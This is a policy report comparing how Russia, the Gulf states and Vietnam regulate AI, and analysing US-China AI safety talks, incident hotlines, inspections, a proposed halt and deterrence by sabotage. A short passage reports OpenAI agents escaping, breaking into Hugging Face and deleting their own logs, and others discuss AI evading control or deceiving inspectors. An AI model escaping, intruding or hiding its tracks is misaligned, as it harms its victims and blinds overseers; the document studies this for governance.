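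The law Putin signed on 26 July creates two kinds of approved model: "sovereign" models, which must be entirely Russian, and "national" ones, which may include foreign components. Both must keep their data and computing in Russia and comply with traditional values, and accredited laboratories will be able to check that they do. Mikhail Mishustin, the prime minister, had given the reason some years earlier. According to Tatar-inform, a regional news agency, he said that Sberbank's GigaChat and the American ChatGPT had different pictures of the world and different ideas of good and bad.

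The Russian government can now reserve whole sectors for approved models, but it can't do so quickly. According to the Association of European Businesses' *Russia adopted its first AI law* (2026), organisations in a reserved sector can keep using a model until September 2032 if they were already using it on 1 March 2027 and its data stays in Russia. The authorities haven't yet set any penalties.

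The law covers models with more than a billion parameters. This threshold determines which models count as large and does not limit their size. Kimi K3, with over 2 trillion parameters, is more than two thousand times the minimum. Interfax's *Russian president signs law on developing AI technologies* (2026) reports that, according to the law's explanatory note, it should help companies develop and adopt large models faster. Dmitry Grigorenko, a deputy prime minister, told the state news channel Vesti in September that the law introduces no bans.

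The Ukraine Crisis Media Center's *Sovereign Intelligence* argues that Russia's models are meant to protect the regime's "ontological security", roughly its sense of what Russia is and stands for, and that this means strict censorship. The centre campaigns for a country at war with Russia, so it has reason to make Russian policy look as bad as possible. But Putin and his ministers make much the same connection between AI and values, and present it as a virtue.

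### Russia's dependence on foreign AI

Russia has produced no frontier model because it is short of computing power, not because Putin is cautious. The country has about 1.8 gigawatts of data-centre capacity, compared with 30.9 in China and 50.4 in the United States, according to 24hod.sk's *Rusko zaostáva v umelej inteligencii, Putin varuje pred prenikaním cudzích hodnôt*. Western sanctions make advanced chips hard to get, and in October 2026 Ukrainian drones hit Yandex and Sberbank data centres that held about 11 percent of Russia's capacity.

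Russian companies therefore use a lot of foreign AI. bne IntelliNews' *Russia adopts AI regulations, lags behind in the race* (2026) says that almost all of Russia's major AI systems are built on foreign models. Tatar-inform describes GigaChat as an exception because Sberbank built its software from scratch, but says that large Russian models run on American chips imported without the makers' permission. The oil company Rosneft, which has close ties to the Kremlin, has called it technically unfeasible to require Russian companies to do all development and training themselves.

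Many companies run Chinese open-weight models such as Qwen and DeepSeek on their own servers. This protects them from the "button" but not from foreign values. ČT24's *Rusko v AI zaostává. Putin se bojí cizích hodnot* points out that Chinese rules require AI content to follow "core socialist values", which may differ from Russian values as much as Western ones do. If Putin is right about subliminal learning, Russian models built on Chinese ones could carry Chinese preferences.

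### Chips and AI agents in the Gulf

The rulers of the UAE have shown much less fear. In June 2025 Sheikh Mohammed bin Rashid, the UAE's prime minister and the ruler of Dubai, announced that an AI system would become an advisory member of the cabinet from January 2026 (The National, *Sheikh Mohammed announces AI system to become advisory UAE Cabinet member*, 2025). The system also advises the boards of all federal bodies and government companies (Abu Dhabi Media Office, *National Artificial Intelligence System*). This is close to the arrangement that Harari warned dictators about, in which an adviser gains influence by being useful. But the people the Emirati system advises can contradict it, and because its role is advisory, they still make the decisions.

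In April 2026 the cabinet went further and adopted a plan to move half of government sectors and services to AI agents within two years. The Dubai Media Office's announcement, *Mohammed bin Rashid unveils framework to deploy agentic AI*, describes the purpose as "autonomous execution and decision-making". Sheikh Mohammed called AI the government's "executive partner" and praised its ability to carry out a series of actions without human intervention. The government will judge ministers partly on how fast they adopt AI, which gives them a reason not to speak up when they think an agent isn't ready.

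The UAE gets most of this technology from the United States. OpenAI's *Introducing Stargate UAE* sets out plans for one gigawatt of data centres in Abu Dhabi, equal to more than half of Russia's entire data-centre capacity. In July 2026, after the UAE had fought alongside the United States against Iran, the Trump administration let G42, the UAE's main AI company, buy American chips freely for at least nine months, according to Hindustan Times' *U.A.E. Rewarded With Coveted AI Chips for Supporting U.S. War in Iran*.

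Semafor's *UAE wins access to US AI chips and other advanced technology* notes that Saudi Arabia doesn't have the same access, but it has been buying too. In May 2025 Crown Prince Mohammed bin Salman launched Humain, a state-owned AI company that he chairs, and it soon announced large orders of Nvidia chips. Humain also offers an Arabic chatbot that it says reflects Islamic and Middle Eastern values. There is less public evidence about how Saudi leaders see the political risks, and the purchases don't show whether they have private doubts.

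The clearest sign of political concern about AI in the Gulf involves what chatbots say. Albergotti (2026) reports in *OpenAI in talks with Abu Dhabi’s G42 to create specialized ChatGPT version* that OpenAI was working with G42 on a ChatGPT for the Emirati government that might have content restrictions. Someone who worked on the project said the UAE hoped the chatbot would follow a political line consistent with the monarchy's. OpenAI would do this by training its existing model further, which costs far less than building a new one.

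Albergotti doubts that such control will last. Users can sometimes trick a model into ignoring its restrictions, and dissidents could pass around altered open-weight models small enough to run on a phone. If they did, the monarchy's opponents could use a chatbot it doesn't control, even though it has bought one that agrees with it.

### Why the Gulf rulers may worry less

Emirati officials explain their policy mainly by citing efficiency, better services and growth, so any account of why they seem unafraid is partly guesswork.

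The UAE's rulers may be enthusiastic about AI partly because only about a tenth of residents are citizens. The government can deport foreign workers who lose their jobs or protest, and oil wealth helps it look after its citizens. AI that replaces workers may therefore look less dangerous in Abu Dhabi than in a Chinese city with many unemployed graduates. But many Emirati citizens work for the government, which is adopting AI agents. Sheikh Mohammed promised to train all federal employees to use AI, though he didn't guarantee their jobs. Saudi Arabia doesn't fit this explanation well, because its rulers are also enthusiastic and most of its more than 30 million people are citizens.

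Relying on American AI adds less danger for the UAE than it would for Russia, because the UAE already relies on the United States for weapons and protection. Washington could still press Putin's "button" on the UAE by stopping sales of chips or access to models, so the country's rulers have tried to make a cut-off costly for Americans. They have promised to invest more than $1 trillion in the United States, and G42 plans to become an American company owned mostly by American investors, though none of this would prevent a future president from cutting the UAE off.

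A buyer also has little influence over whether AI escapes human control. If the UAE refused to buy OpenAI's products, it would give up the benefits and still face most of the risk that OpenAI loses control of a system. This reasoning doesn't apply to the AI agents inside the government, because Emirati rulers can limit those agents' powers.

Abu Dhabi's ruling family may feel safe because it controls the technology at home. Sheikh Tahnoon bin Zayed, the UAE president's brother, chairs the AI company G42, serves as national security adviser and leads the country's biggest sovereign wealth fund. A ruler worried about the AI-enabled coups that Davidson and colleagues describe would want to divide those jobs among several people, but the president evidently trusts his brother with all three.

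### Vietnam's content rules

Vietnam is the closest match to China, because its Communist Party allows no legal opposition and uses much of the same language as China's. It too warns about hostile forces, which it accuses of "peaceful evolution", an attempt to end communist rule by spreading ideas instead of fighting. Vietnam's 2018 Cybersecurity Law banned online propaganda against the state and required internet companies to remove it within 24 hours of an official request. A new Cybersecurity Law, passed in December 2025, replaced the 2018 law on 1 July 2026.

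Vietnam's National Assembly passed the country's first general AI law in December 2025, and it took effect in March 2026. The law classifies AI systems as high, medium or low risk by the harm they could do. It bans using AI to create or spread fake content that could seriously endanger national security or public order. It also requires people to keep control over what AI systems decide and do. As with similar phrases in China, this requirement could be about preventing a machine from resisting its operators, or just about making officials take responsibility for automated decisions.

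The law doesn't limit how large or capable a model may be, and Vietnam's leaders want more capable AI. In December 2024 the Politburo set a target for Vietnam to rank among the top three countries in Southeast Asia for AI research and development by 2030. Most of the evidence about Vietnam is laws and targets like these. They show which uses of AI officials want to punish, but reveal little about whether the leaders think AI itself could remove them from power.

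### The same three questions for each country

| Country | Danger named | Response | Limit on capability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Russia | Foreign values, a supplier's "button", cyberattacks | Russian models, checks on values, reserved sectors | None known, but chips are scarce |
| UAE | Little in public; wants chatbots to follow the monarchy's line | American chips, a tailored ChatGPT, AI agents in government | None known |
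| Saudi Arabia | Little in public | American chips, a state AI company, an Arabic chatbot | None known |
| Vietnam | Fake content and propaganda against the state | Content bans, risk levels, targets for AI research | None known |

Russia is the strongest evidence against a general link between fearing AI and restraining it. Putin says openly that AI could change how his citizens think, and he concludes that Russia needs more AI. This makes sense for the danger he describes, because Russians who give up ChatGPT will want a replacement that works, and a weak Russian chatbot would send them back to it.

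None of the four governments has had to decide whether to stop a model that might become too powerful to control, so we don't know what they would do. Rulers who buy or copy their AI might become much more careful if their own engineers were about to build a superintelligence, or less careful, because a country that had finally caught up would be reluctant to stop.

A fairer comparison is how much each government lets AI do, since all of them can make that choice today. Putin wants a list of actions that agents can't take without a person involved, while the Emirati leaders, who talk less about AI's dangers than he does, promote ministers' use of agents that act on their own. Two governments are too few to establish a pattern, and Putin's list doesn't exist yet, but the contrast fits Harari's advice that dictators be careful about letting AI into government.

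## What agreements shared fears could support

Two governments can cooperate against a danger that threatens them both, such as an epidemic, but cooperation is much harder when they fear each other. The last step in the hopeful argument, that restraint in China would lead to agreements with the United States, therefore depends on what China's leaders fear as well as how much they fear it.

| Fear | Who has it | Possible agreement | How to check it |
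|---|---|---|---|
| AI escapes human control | Both, though Beijing says less about it | Incident notices, limits on training | Reports from victims, counts of AI chips, inspections |
| Criminals or terrorists attack with AI | Both | Shared testing methods, protection of model weights | Each side runs the tests itself |
| AI starts a nuclear war | Both | Human control of nuclear weapons | Almost impossible |
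| The other government uses AI against it | Each fears the other | Promises not to attack certain targets | Difficult, because attackers can hide |

### Dangers to both governments

In 2023 both governments signed the Bletchley Declaration, which warned of "unintended issues of control relating to alignment with human intent", as quoted in *US-China perspectives on extreme AI risks and global governance* (2024). The simplest agreement about loss of control is a promise to warn each other. If an American AI agent escaped and broke into a Chinese bank, the bank's engineers would see what looked like an attack by American hackers, and Beijing might retaliate. A prompt warning from Washington could prevent that. The incident channel the two governments agreed on in September 2026 could carry such a warning.

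But a government can only report what it knows. When about 700 OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, OpenAI didn't realise they had escaped until Hugging Face told it, according to the Los Angeles Times. The agents had edited and deleted their own activity logs. If the victim had been Chinese, Beijing would have known before Washington did.

Neither government can be sure that the other reports everything, but hiding an escape is risky if the victim is likely to discover it. The two governments also need to agree on what counts as an incident. In mid-November, public statements still didn't explain who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026).

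Both governments also worry about attacks by criminals and terrorists. China's commerce ministry gave "non-state actors" as a reason for its proposed export rules in October. The American paper *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) compares AI chips to enriched uranium. After the Soviet Union collapsed, the United States helped Russia secure its uranium and chemical weapons, because a theft would have endangered Americans too. The paper argues that Washington should urge China to guard its AI chips for the same reason.

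The two governments could also compare methods for testing whether a model helps people make weapons. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said on 10 November that he expected them to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release (The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026)). Checking the results would be easier for the Americans because they can download a Chinese open-weight model and test it themselves, as they did with Kimi K3. China can't do the same with Anthropic's or OpenAI's best models.

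Whether the two governments share this fear also depends on who the attackers are. Both would worry about a terrorist trying to make a virus, but only Beijing would worry about a Chinese exile using AI to write leaflets, since the Party counts its political opponents among the hostile forces.

The third fear has already produced a pledge. In November 2024, Xi and Joe Biden, then the US president, agreed that people should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. Nobody has a good way to check whether either country is keeping the pledge. An inspector would have to see how each country's command system works, which is what an enemy planning to attack that system would want to know. Officials could also change the software after the inspector left.

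The pledge may hold anyway, because neither government has much reason to break it. A machine that launched missiles by mistake could get its own country destroyed, and a Party so protective of its power is unlikely to want software making that decision. The governments would be most tempted to break the pledge in a crisis, if generals thought people would be too slow to respond to an attack.

### When the other government is the danger

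Most of Beijing's published fears belong in the last row of the table. Five of the six dangers Chen Yixin lists come from adversaries, chiefly the United States, which is also the other party to any deal.

Americans have similar complaints about China. When the two governments met in Geneva in May 2024 to discuss the risks of AI, US officials raised China's "misuse of AI" and Chinese officials objected to American "restrictions and pressure" (PBS's *In first AI dialogue, US cites misuse of AI by China*).

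Rivals can still make agreements about what they do to each other. Washington and Beijing could promise not to use AI to attack power grids or fake videos of each other's leaders. But each would be giving up something its intelligence services might want to do, and it would be hard to prove who had broken the promise. Some of Chen's other complaints couldn't lead to a mutual promise. China can ask the United States to lift its export controls, but that would be an American concession, and the controls exist partly because Washington fears what China would do with the chips.

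An American president couldn't promise to limit "harmful information" the way China does. The first danger Chen names is political rumours, and Chinese rules ban AI content that incites people to overturn the socialist system. In the United States, the First Amendment generally stops the government from ordering companies to suppress political opinions.

The two countries' technical standards show the same difference. One Chinese state-linked institute tested whether models gave out information on hazardous chemicals, but classified the test under "content security", alongside gambling and pornography. If two delegations agreed to test for "harmful content", both might have nerve gas in mind, but the Chinese might also mean discussion of Tiananmen Square. An agreement would have to name each danger separately.

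### Common ground in the two countries' documents

That example comes from *Promising Topics for U.S.-China Dialogues on AI Risks and Governance* (Siddiqui, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025). They compared 30 Chinese and 14 American documents, including regulations, company white papers and the reports that companies publish with new models. They left out international declarations to focus on what each country said to its own people. Bilingual researchers picked out 430 passages, sorted them by risk or policy, and graded the overlap between the countries as strong, moderate or weak.

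The overlap was strong on unreliable AI and on users not knowing enough about the systems they deal with. Both countries also wanted to use AI to improve safety, for example by finding flaws in software, and to consult outside experts. The overlap was weak on privacy and moderate on dangerous capabilities such as hacking and weapons design. The documents overlapped fairly well on chemical and biological weapons, but the American ones contained much more about AI that copies itself or evades human control.

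The US and China agreed most about ordinary product safety, which gives neither of them a reason to slow down. Siddiqui and colleagues recommend that the governments discuss how to test for capabilities that threaten national security and how to keep advanced AI away from non-state actors. They would leave reliability to standards bodies and the labelling of AI-generated content to companies. Experts in unofficial talks could discuss newer ideas, such as special rules for models trained with more than a certain amount of computing power.

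The US and China could both want videos to be labelled, but for different reasons. A label shows where a video came from without restricting who can watch it, so it could help against fake speeches by Xi or Trump. But it could also help the Chinese police find someone who made a video as a joke.

The researchers collected the documents in April 2024. Of the 189 American passages, 161 came from the executive branch, many of them from a Biden order that Donald Trump has since rescinded. Chinese experts and Xi now talk more about loss of control, while Trump called the growing concern about AI's dangers a "hoax" in September 2026. If Siddiqui and colleagues repeated the study today, they might find that official American documents, which had shown more worry about loss of control than Chinese ones, now show less.

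### Safety research that rivals could share

Even when two countries fear the same thing, sharing research on it can be dangerous. Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues (2025), in *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?*, list four risks:

- The research could make AI more capable everywhere.
- It could help the rival more than it helps the country sharing it.
- It could reveal secrets, such as weaknesses in a country's power grid.
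- It could give the rival a chance to do harm, for example by hiding a back door in software that both countries use.

They applied this list to four areas of research and judged two safer than the others. The first is *verification*, the ways one side checks that the other is keeping an agreement. A method for proving how much computing power a company used to train a model doesn't make the model any better. The main worry is that one country could secretly build a flaw into the tools that lets it fake compliance. Bucknall and colleagues suggest developing the tools in public and paying people who find flaws.

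The second safer area is shared protocols, such as a common definition of an AI incident or rules on when a developer should stop training. Protocols mostly consist of what both sides already know, so they needn't reveal much. However, governments sometimes shape international standards to suit their own companies.

Shared infrastructure is riskier because a computer cluster built for safety research could also train a dangerous model. Less obviously, joint testing can give developers methods for improving their products, because testers look for ways to raise a model's performance to find out the most it can do. For example, researchers found that models did better on many tasks when told to "think step by step", and some developers have since built that instruction into their models. Tests of hacking ability may also reveal which of a country's own systems are easiest to attack.

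The risk of the exchange that Bessent described therefore depends on what the two governments share. They could compare who tests a model, how long before release and what happens if it fails, without revealing much. Exchanging the actual tests for biological weapons could be quite risky.

These ratings are expert judgements, and the paper has no authors from Chinese institutions. Chinese officials might rank the risks differently. They might object more to foreign inspectors than to a shared computer cluster, which would give their researchers access to chips they can't easily buy.

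### Cold War precedents

The United States and the Soviet Union made several narrow safety agreements while preparing for nuclear war with each other. During the Cuban Missile Crisis of 1962, messages between their leaders took hours to arrive. In June 1963 they agreed to set up a hotline between Washington and Moscow. It used teleprinters, so both sides had a written text to study. During the Arab-Israeli war of 1967, President Lyndon Johnson used the hotline to explain that American aircraft were on their way to help a damaged US ship, so that the Soviets would not mistake them for an attack.

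In 1971 the two governments also promised to tell each other immediately about any accidental or unexplained incident that might detonate a nuclear weapon and risk starting a war. Each would also give notice before testing a missile that would fly beyond its borders towards the other country. The agreement had no inspectors, but both sides had radar and satellites that could detect a missile launch, so a government that said nothing about a stray missile would have been taking an enormous risk.

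A country could benefit from sharing safety technology with a rival even if it got nothing in return. In the early 1960s, according to Bucknall and colleagues, American officials explained to the Soviets the basic design of the locks that prevent unauthorized use of nuclear weapons. Early locks were simple enough to describe without revealing secrets about the weapons, and they wouldn't help anyone build a better bomb. The United States benefited because a Soviet officer who launched a missile without orders might have hit an American city.

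These measures were cheap, revealed little and protected each country from its enemy's mistakes as well as its own. An AI incident channel has the same advantages, but AI is harder to handle in several ways.

The American and Soviet governments owned all of their nuclear weapons, while private companies own most of the advanced AI models and may be the first to learn of an accident. A nuclear explosion is also unmistakable, whereas an AI incident might look like a software fault, a crime or foreign spying. Unlike a lock on a weapon, a safety method for AI may also improve the technology itself. Training models on people's ratings of their answers makes them both better behaved and more useful, so a country that shared such a method might improve its rival's products.

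Washington and Moscow had also frightened each other badly in the Cuban Missile Crisis of 1962. A writer who recently toured Chinese AI companies told The Wire China that, before the trip, friends in the Biden administration had said they would have welcomed arms-control talks on AI but thought China had no "muscle memory" of that crisis. In China, the writer was surprised that people brought up AI safety unprompted. But these were researchers and company staff, and it is mainly the leaders who have to manage a crisis who learn from it.

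A hotline also works only if the other side answers. After an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon in February 2023, the US defence secretary asked to speak to the Chinese defence minister, and Beijing declined.

### Inspections and secrets

Incident notices can work without inspectors, but a limit on training probably can't, because each government would worry that the other was secretly training a larger model. The Los Angeles Times reports that senior US officials doubt they could verify or enforce any AI agreement with China.

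The political scientists Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe say this is so difficult because AI is in an arms-control "dead zone". They make the argument in *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), a collection from the American research organisation RAND and the University of Pennsylvania. A satellite photograph of a missile silo reveals a lot, because a silo has only one use. But a data centre could be used to run a shopping site or to design weapons, and an inspector would have to look at commercial and military secrets to find out which.

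Vaynman and Volpe propose that leading countries and companies form an "AI cartel" and make military AI easy to tell apart from civilian AI, for example by using different hardware. Companies would have a reason to join if members got government contracts and outsiders lost access to valuable markets. The plan might make an arms race easier to manage, but it wouldn't do much about loss of control, since a company's civilian research model could be the AI that escapes.

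Inspections don't have to be perfect to be useful. In the earlier assurance game, China needed to be about 64 percent sure of American restraint before it held back. Suppose that China's leaders think there is a 50 percent chance that the United States will keep its promise. Inspectors would catch a violation with probability *d* and never raise a false alarm. If they find nothing, China's confidence becomes

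0.5 ÷ (0.5 + 0.5 × (1 − d))

If inspectors catch 30 percent of violations, a clean report raises China's confidence that the United States is complying to only about 59 percent, so China still races. If they catch 80 percent, its confidence rises to 83 percent and it holds back. Inspectors have to catch at least about 44 percent of violations for China to hold back. If China's leaders start out only 20 percent sure that the United States is complying, that minimum rises to about 86 percent. The numbers are invented, but they show that governments that trust each other less need more intrusive inspections, which they are also less likely to allow.

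Technology might make this easier. The Open Skies Treaty let countries fly unarmed aircraft over each other's territory with certified sensors that recorded only an agreed level of detail. Hendrycks and colleagues suggest an equivalent in which an AI inspects a data centre and reports only whether it complies with the rules. They call the idea speculative. Both governments would also have to trust the inspecting AI, which would be hard if they made the agreement because they fear that AI might deceive them.

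### Why Beijing might still refuse

Daniel Remler objects that leaders can dislike uncontrollable AI without wanting to negotiate about it. His objection is convincing for most of the Party's fears. The Party can censor chatbots, inspect Chinese companies and keep AI out of government decisions without asking the United States for anything. An AI that escapes from an American laboratory is different, because Chinese law can't stop the laboratory from building it. If China's leaders come to take that danger seriously, they will have a reason to negotiate that they don't have now.

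Chinese leaders might still see limits as a trap. Before the September talks, the state-linked account Yuyuan Tantian warned that the United States could use AI safety to contain China, according to a column in Jewish World Review. Some Americans have the opposite suspicion. Chris McGuire, who worked on chip controls in the Biden administration, thinks China sees American interest in talks as a chance to extract concessions and close the gap (Domino Theory's *How chip export controls might factor into the U.S.-China AI safety dialogue*).

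MacCarthy and Schonander (2026), in *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks*, would avoid both problems by limiting the talks to technical experts exchanging methods for dealing with cyberattacks, weapons and unreliable AI. They would leave out export controls and open-source policy. Both sides could accept this, but it would give China little of what Chen asked for, so Beijing might not send its best people.

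Henry Gao objects that Beijing won't trade away political security, or its control over Chinese data, for an agreement on AI safety. But China could agree to incident notices and human control of nuclear weapons without giving up either, and it could go on censoring chatbots as before. Foreign inspections of Chinese data centres would be harder for Beijing to accept, because those centres hold the records of Chinese citizens, companies and officials. Gao's objection therefore rules out very little of what the two governments have discussed so far, but it is a serious problem for a verified limit on training.

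Hinton hopes that countries will share ways of preventing a takeover. This would avoid some of these problems, because a country could publish such a method without letting anyone inspect its data centres. Some cooperation also doesn't require trust. In Brookings' *The Beijing Brief* (2026), a guest named Edelman says that the unofficial dialogue on AI in national security, which Brookings and Tsinghua University have led for seven years, is based on mutual interest rather than mutual trust. Mutual interest may be enough for the two governments to exchange warnings, but a halt would require much more from both.

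### A verified halt

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) is the most detailed plan for a halt. The researchers work at MIRI and think superintelligence built with anything like current methods would probably escape control. In their draft, the United States and China would lead a coalition to halt progress towards superintelligence, perhaps for decades, until researchers have shown over many years that they can make such systems safe.

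The agreement would ban any training run of more than 10^24 calculations. Coalition officials would have to approve and monitor runs between 10^22 and 10^24. DeepSeek's R1 model took about 4 × 10^24 calculations to train, four times the maximum, and China's largest runs have used about twenty times the maximum. People could still use existing models, and companies could still develop AI for specific jobs such as driving cars.

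Governments would enforce the limits by controlling chips. Intelligence agencies and police would track down existing AI chips, and nobody could keep more than the equivalent of 16 Nvidia H100s, worth about $500,000 in 2025, outside a monitored building. Someone who cheated with a hidden cluster of 16 H100s would need about two years to reach the banned amount of computation, assuming each chip does about 10^15 useful calculations a second.

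That protection would soon disappear if researchers kept finding better methods. Scher and colleagues cite a historical estimate that the computing power needed to reach a given level of ability falls by a factor of three each year. At that rate, it would be 81 times smaller after four years, and the 16 chips could do the same job in about nine days. The draft therefore also bans research that would make general AI more capable. Governments would check compliance through intelligence work, interviews and whistleblowers, which might be feasible because only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the necessary skills.

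Countries that broke the rules would first face sanctions, and then possibly action to disrupt their AI projects. Scher and colleagues admit that the agreement would mean giving up useful technology, exposing secrets and ending the American lead. China's leaders might still think it favoured the United States, because American companies could keep using the better models they already have.

The draft would also require governments to centralise computing and watch researchers, which could help an authoritarian ruler. Scher and colleagues reply that a superintelligence controlled by a few people would concentrate power even more. The Party might not mind these requirements, since it already supervises its AI companies closely, but it would probably object more to American inspectors.

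Scher and colleagues accept that neither government was worried enough in 2025 to agree to this. The hopeful argument about China would have to be right that its leaders specifically fear losing control of AI, and American leaders would have to share that fear. A government worried mainly about hostile forces has no reason to stop improving the AI it uses against them.

### Deterrence by sabotage

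Hendrycks and colleagues think a voluntary halt would fail because armies want many of the capabilities it would ban. They expect governments to restrain each other with threats instead. If one country came close to a superintelligence that could dominate the others, its rivals would sabotage the project. Knowing this, each country would have less reason to try. They call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the mutual assured destruction that discouraged nuclear war.

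A rival would begin by spying on the project. It might then secretly damage training runs, hack the data centre's cooling or power supply and, as a last resort, bomb the site. Hendrycks and colleagues want governments to tell each other which steps they would take, so that nobody mistakes sabotage for the start of a wider war. They also want companies to build large data centres far from cities. The threat of sabotage would give countries a reason to accept inspections, which could protect an ordinary data centre by showing that nothing dangerous was going on inside.

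This plan fits Beijing's published fears better than a halt does. China's leaders could accept it even if they don't believe that AI might escape control, as long as they fear that the United States could use AI to dominate them. Chen's article leaves little doubt that they do fear this.

*Against racing to AGI* (2025) objects that such deterrence could lead to military escalation and would probably slow AI development without stopping it permanently. If projects became hard to hack or sabotage, only the threat of missiles would be left, which would be very unstable. Karl Mueller, another contributor to the RAND collection, points out that stability also depends on what leaders expect AI to do, whether or not they are right. A Party that already suspects hostile forces of trying to overthrow it might see an attack on one data centre as the start of something larger.

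Sabotage could also undermine the incident channel. Hendrycks and colleagues note that training runs are unpredictable even without interference, so an attack is easy to disguise as an ordinary fault. If the United States and China were secretly damaging each other's models, engineers who saw an AI behave strangely wouldn't know whether the cause was an accident or an attack. Their government might then hesitate to report it, because the saboteurs could learn from the report that their attack had worked.

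## What US-China talks have produced

The American and Chinese governments have held official talks on AI since 2024. They have promised to keep humans in control of the decision to use nuclear weapons, continue talking about AI and set up the incident channel, but neither has accepted any limit on the models its companies build. Trump and his treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, have also described understandings with Xi that do not appear in any published text.

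### Geneva and Lima, 2024

The talks grew out of a meeting between Xi and Joe Biden in Woodside, California, in November 2023. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Fears of an AI breakthrough force the U.S. and China to talk* (2026), Xi and his foreign minister seemed convinced that the two governments needed an emergency line for AI. They authorised the talks that opened in Geneva in May 2024.

The US-China talks on AI in Geneva went badly. Four people who attended told the Los Angeles Times that the Chinese delegation treated American worries about runaway AI as academic and soon turned the conversation to export controls. Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, said Chinese officials naturally see any American proposal to limit an AI capability as a trap.

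Accounts of what Chinese officials say in private are rare, and this one counts against the idea that fear of losing control led them to join the talks. But it is more than two years old. China had sent diplomats instead of technical experts, and the models of 2024 were much less capable of causing trouble on their own.

Biden and Xi met again in Lima, Peru, in November 2024 and endorsed human control of nuclear weapons. The idea had already come up in unofficial talks between Brookings and Tsinghua University. Colin Kahl, who led the American side, says in the Brookings Institution's *How will artificial intelligence impact security relations* (2025) that the experts had met 11 times since October 2019 and agreed on human control of nuclear launches, among other points. They had also published a shared glossary of AI terms, because the lack of common definitions made it hard to understand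 each other's positions.

The pledge may be narrower than it sounds. The Los Angeles Times describes an agreement to keep AI out of nuclear command and control, but Kahl describes a principle about launch decisions. By Kahl's description, either country could use AI in command and control to warn a general of incoming missiles without breaking the pledge, as long as the general decided how to respond.

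Sullivan advised the incoming Trump administration to continue the talks, but says it didn't seem particularly interested.

### Beijing, May 2026

The Trump administration became interested in AI talks with China in the spring of 2026, after Anthropic's Mythos showed how good AI had become at breaking into computer systems. Officials told the Los Angeles Times that alarm about Mythos in both capitals had led to quiet discussions about an emergency channel before Trump's state visit to Beijing. But Aalok Mehta, who directs an AI centre at the Center for Strategic and International Studies, an American think tank, said at the time that almost no US policymakers supported formal AI governance talks with China.

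The visit produced an agreement to talk. Chinese foreign ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun said on 19 May that Trump and Xi had held "constructive exchanges" on AI and that their governments would hold a dialogue (South China Morning Post, 2026).

### Washington, September 2026

Bessent met the Chinese vice premier, He Lifeng, in New York on 20 September, four days before Xi arrived at the White House. On 21 September, Bessent said they had agreed on a formal dialogue that would include an "incident line", according to *US, China to meet again on AI safety in two months*. He wanted the two governments to agree on the main dangers, and gave uncontrollable agents and non-state actors as examples. So the American side put loss of control on the agenda, but Bessent didn't propose limits on development. He said AI companies were responsible for their own agents and could slow down whenever they liked.

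China's commerce ministry counts the September talks as the first session of the dialogue. Global Times' *China, US agree to convene the next AI dialogue* reports that Bessent and Vice Premier He will lead it within the two countries' existing trade consultations.

Before meeting Xi on 24 September, Trump wrote on social media that AI would be a big topic but that he wanted to "leave it exactly where it is". He said this was China's position too, and added, "Our guardrail is the DOJ [US Department of Justice]!" Xi put AI first among the subjects for the two countries to discuss, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Xi, in lavish Trump summit, urges ‘human control’ over AI*. He said both countries had the ability and the responsibility to keep AI "always under human control".

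These statements differ less than they seem to. Trump refused to negotiate limits, but Xi didn't publicly ask for any. A government can call for human control and still build AI as fast as it can, as long as it trusts its engineers. ABP Live's *Trump Hails ‘Very Productive’ Talks With Xi Jinping, Says ‘Tremendous Things’ Ahead* reports that both leaders had resisted calls from parts of the American technology industry to slow down.

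Both governments published accounts of the results. The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026) quotes the White House's version, and The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks* quotes the Chinese foreign ministry's. They differ mainly in what they call the technology:

| | White House | Chinese foreign ministry |
|---|---|---|
| Name of the talks | US-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue | China-US AI Dialogue |
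| Purpose | To exchange views on risks and benefits | The same |
| Next exchange | By November 2026 | In November |
| Communication channel | For "SI incidents" | For "AI incidents" |
| The term "super intelligence" | The leaders agreed to use it | China "respects the US side's wording" |

Trump said Xi seemed to like the term "super intelligence". In a separate statement quoted in Mint's *US-China AI hotline*, the ministry neither confirmed nor denied this. The difference in terminology could cause trouble if the two governments ever negotiate limits, because an "SI incident" in an American document could involve an ordinary chatbot.

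The Chinese account also included a planned memorandum on crisis communications between the two armed forces, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel*. The memorandum could help if an AI accident looked like an attack, because soldiers might have to decide how to respond before anyone knew the cause.

The two governments still disagreed about who should write the rules for AI. On 28 September Guo said the United Nations should have a central role (Yeni Şafak's *China calls US AI dialogue 'important pathway' for global governance*). In October China's foreign minister, Wang Yi, said the two countries should discuss "globally applicable rules and standards" (Xinhua's *China's top diplomat calls for China-U.S. joint efforts on AI development, governance* (2026)). Trump rejected global rules a month later while he was in China.

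### Shenzhen, November 2026

Trump and Xi were due to meet for the third time that year at the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation (APEC) summit in Shenzhen. In a video call on 6 November, Chinese negotiators complained to Bessent about new American trade restrictions. The Chinese summary of the call, in Xinhua's *Chinese vice premier holds video call with U.S. treasury secretary, trade representative* (2026), doesn't mention AI.

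Four days later, Bessent spoke in New York about relations with China. He said the AI dialogue was meant to guard against shared risks and "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems", according to Business Standard's *US, China must stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation, rivalry* (2026). He expected the Shenzhen meeting to advance the dialogue, but warned against illusions about the differences between the two countries.

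On 16 November the US Commerce Department restricted the rental of advanced chips to Chinese companies. Bessent's department helped draft the restrictions, according to a report that NDTV republished. China's commerce ministry threatened countermeasures, but Xi went ahead with the meeting and greeted Trump at the airport with a hug.

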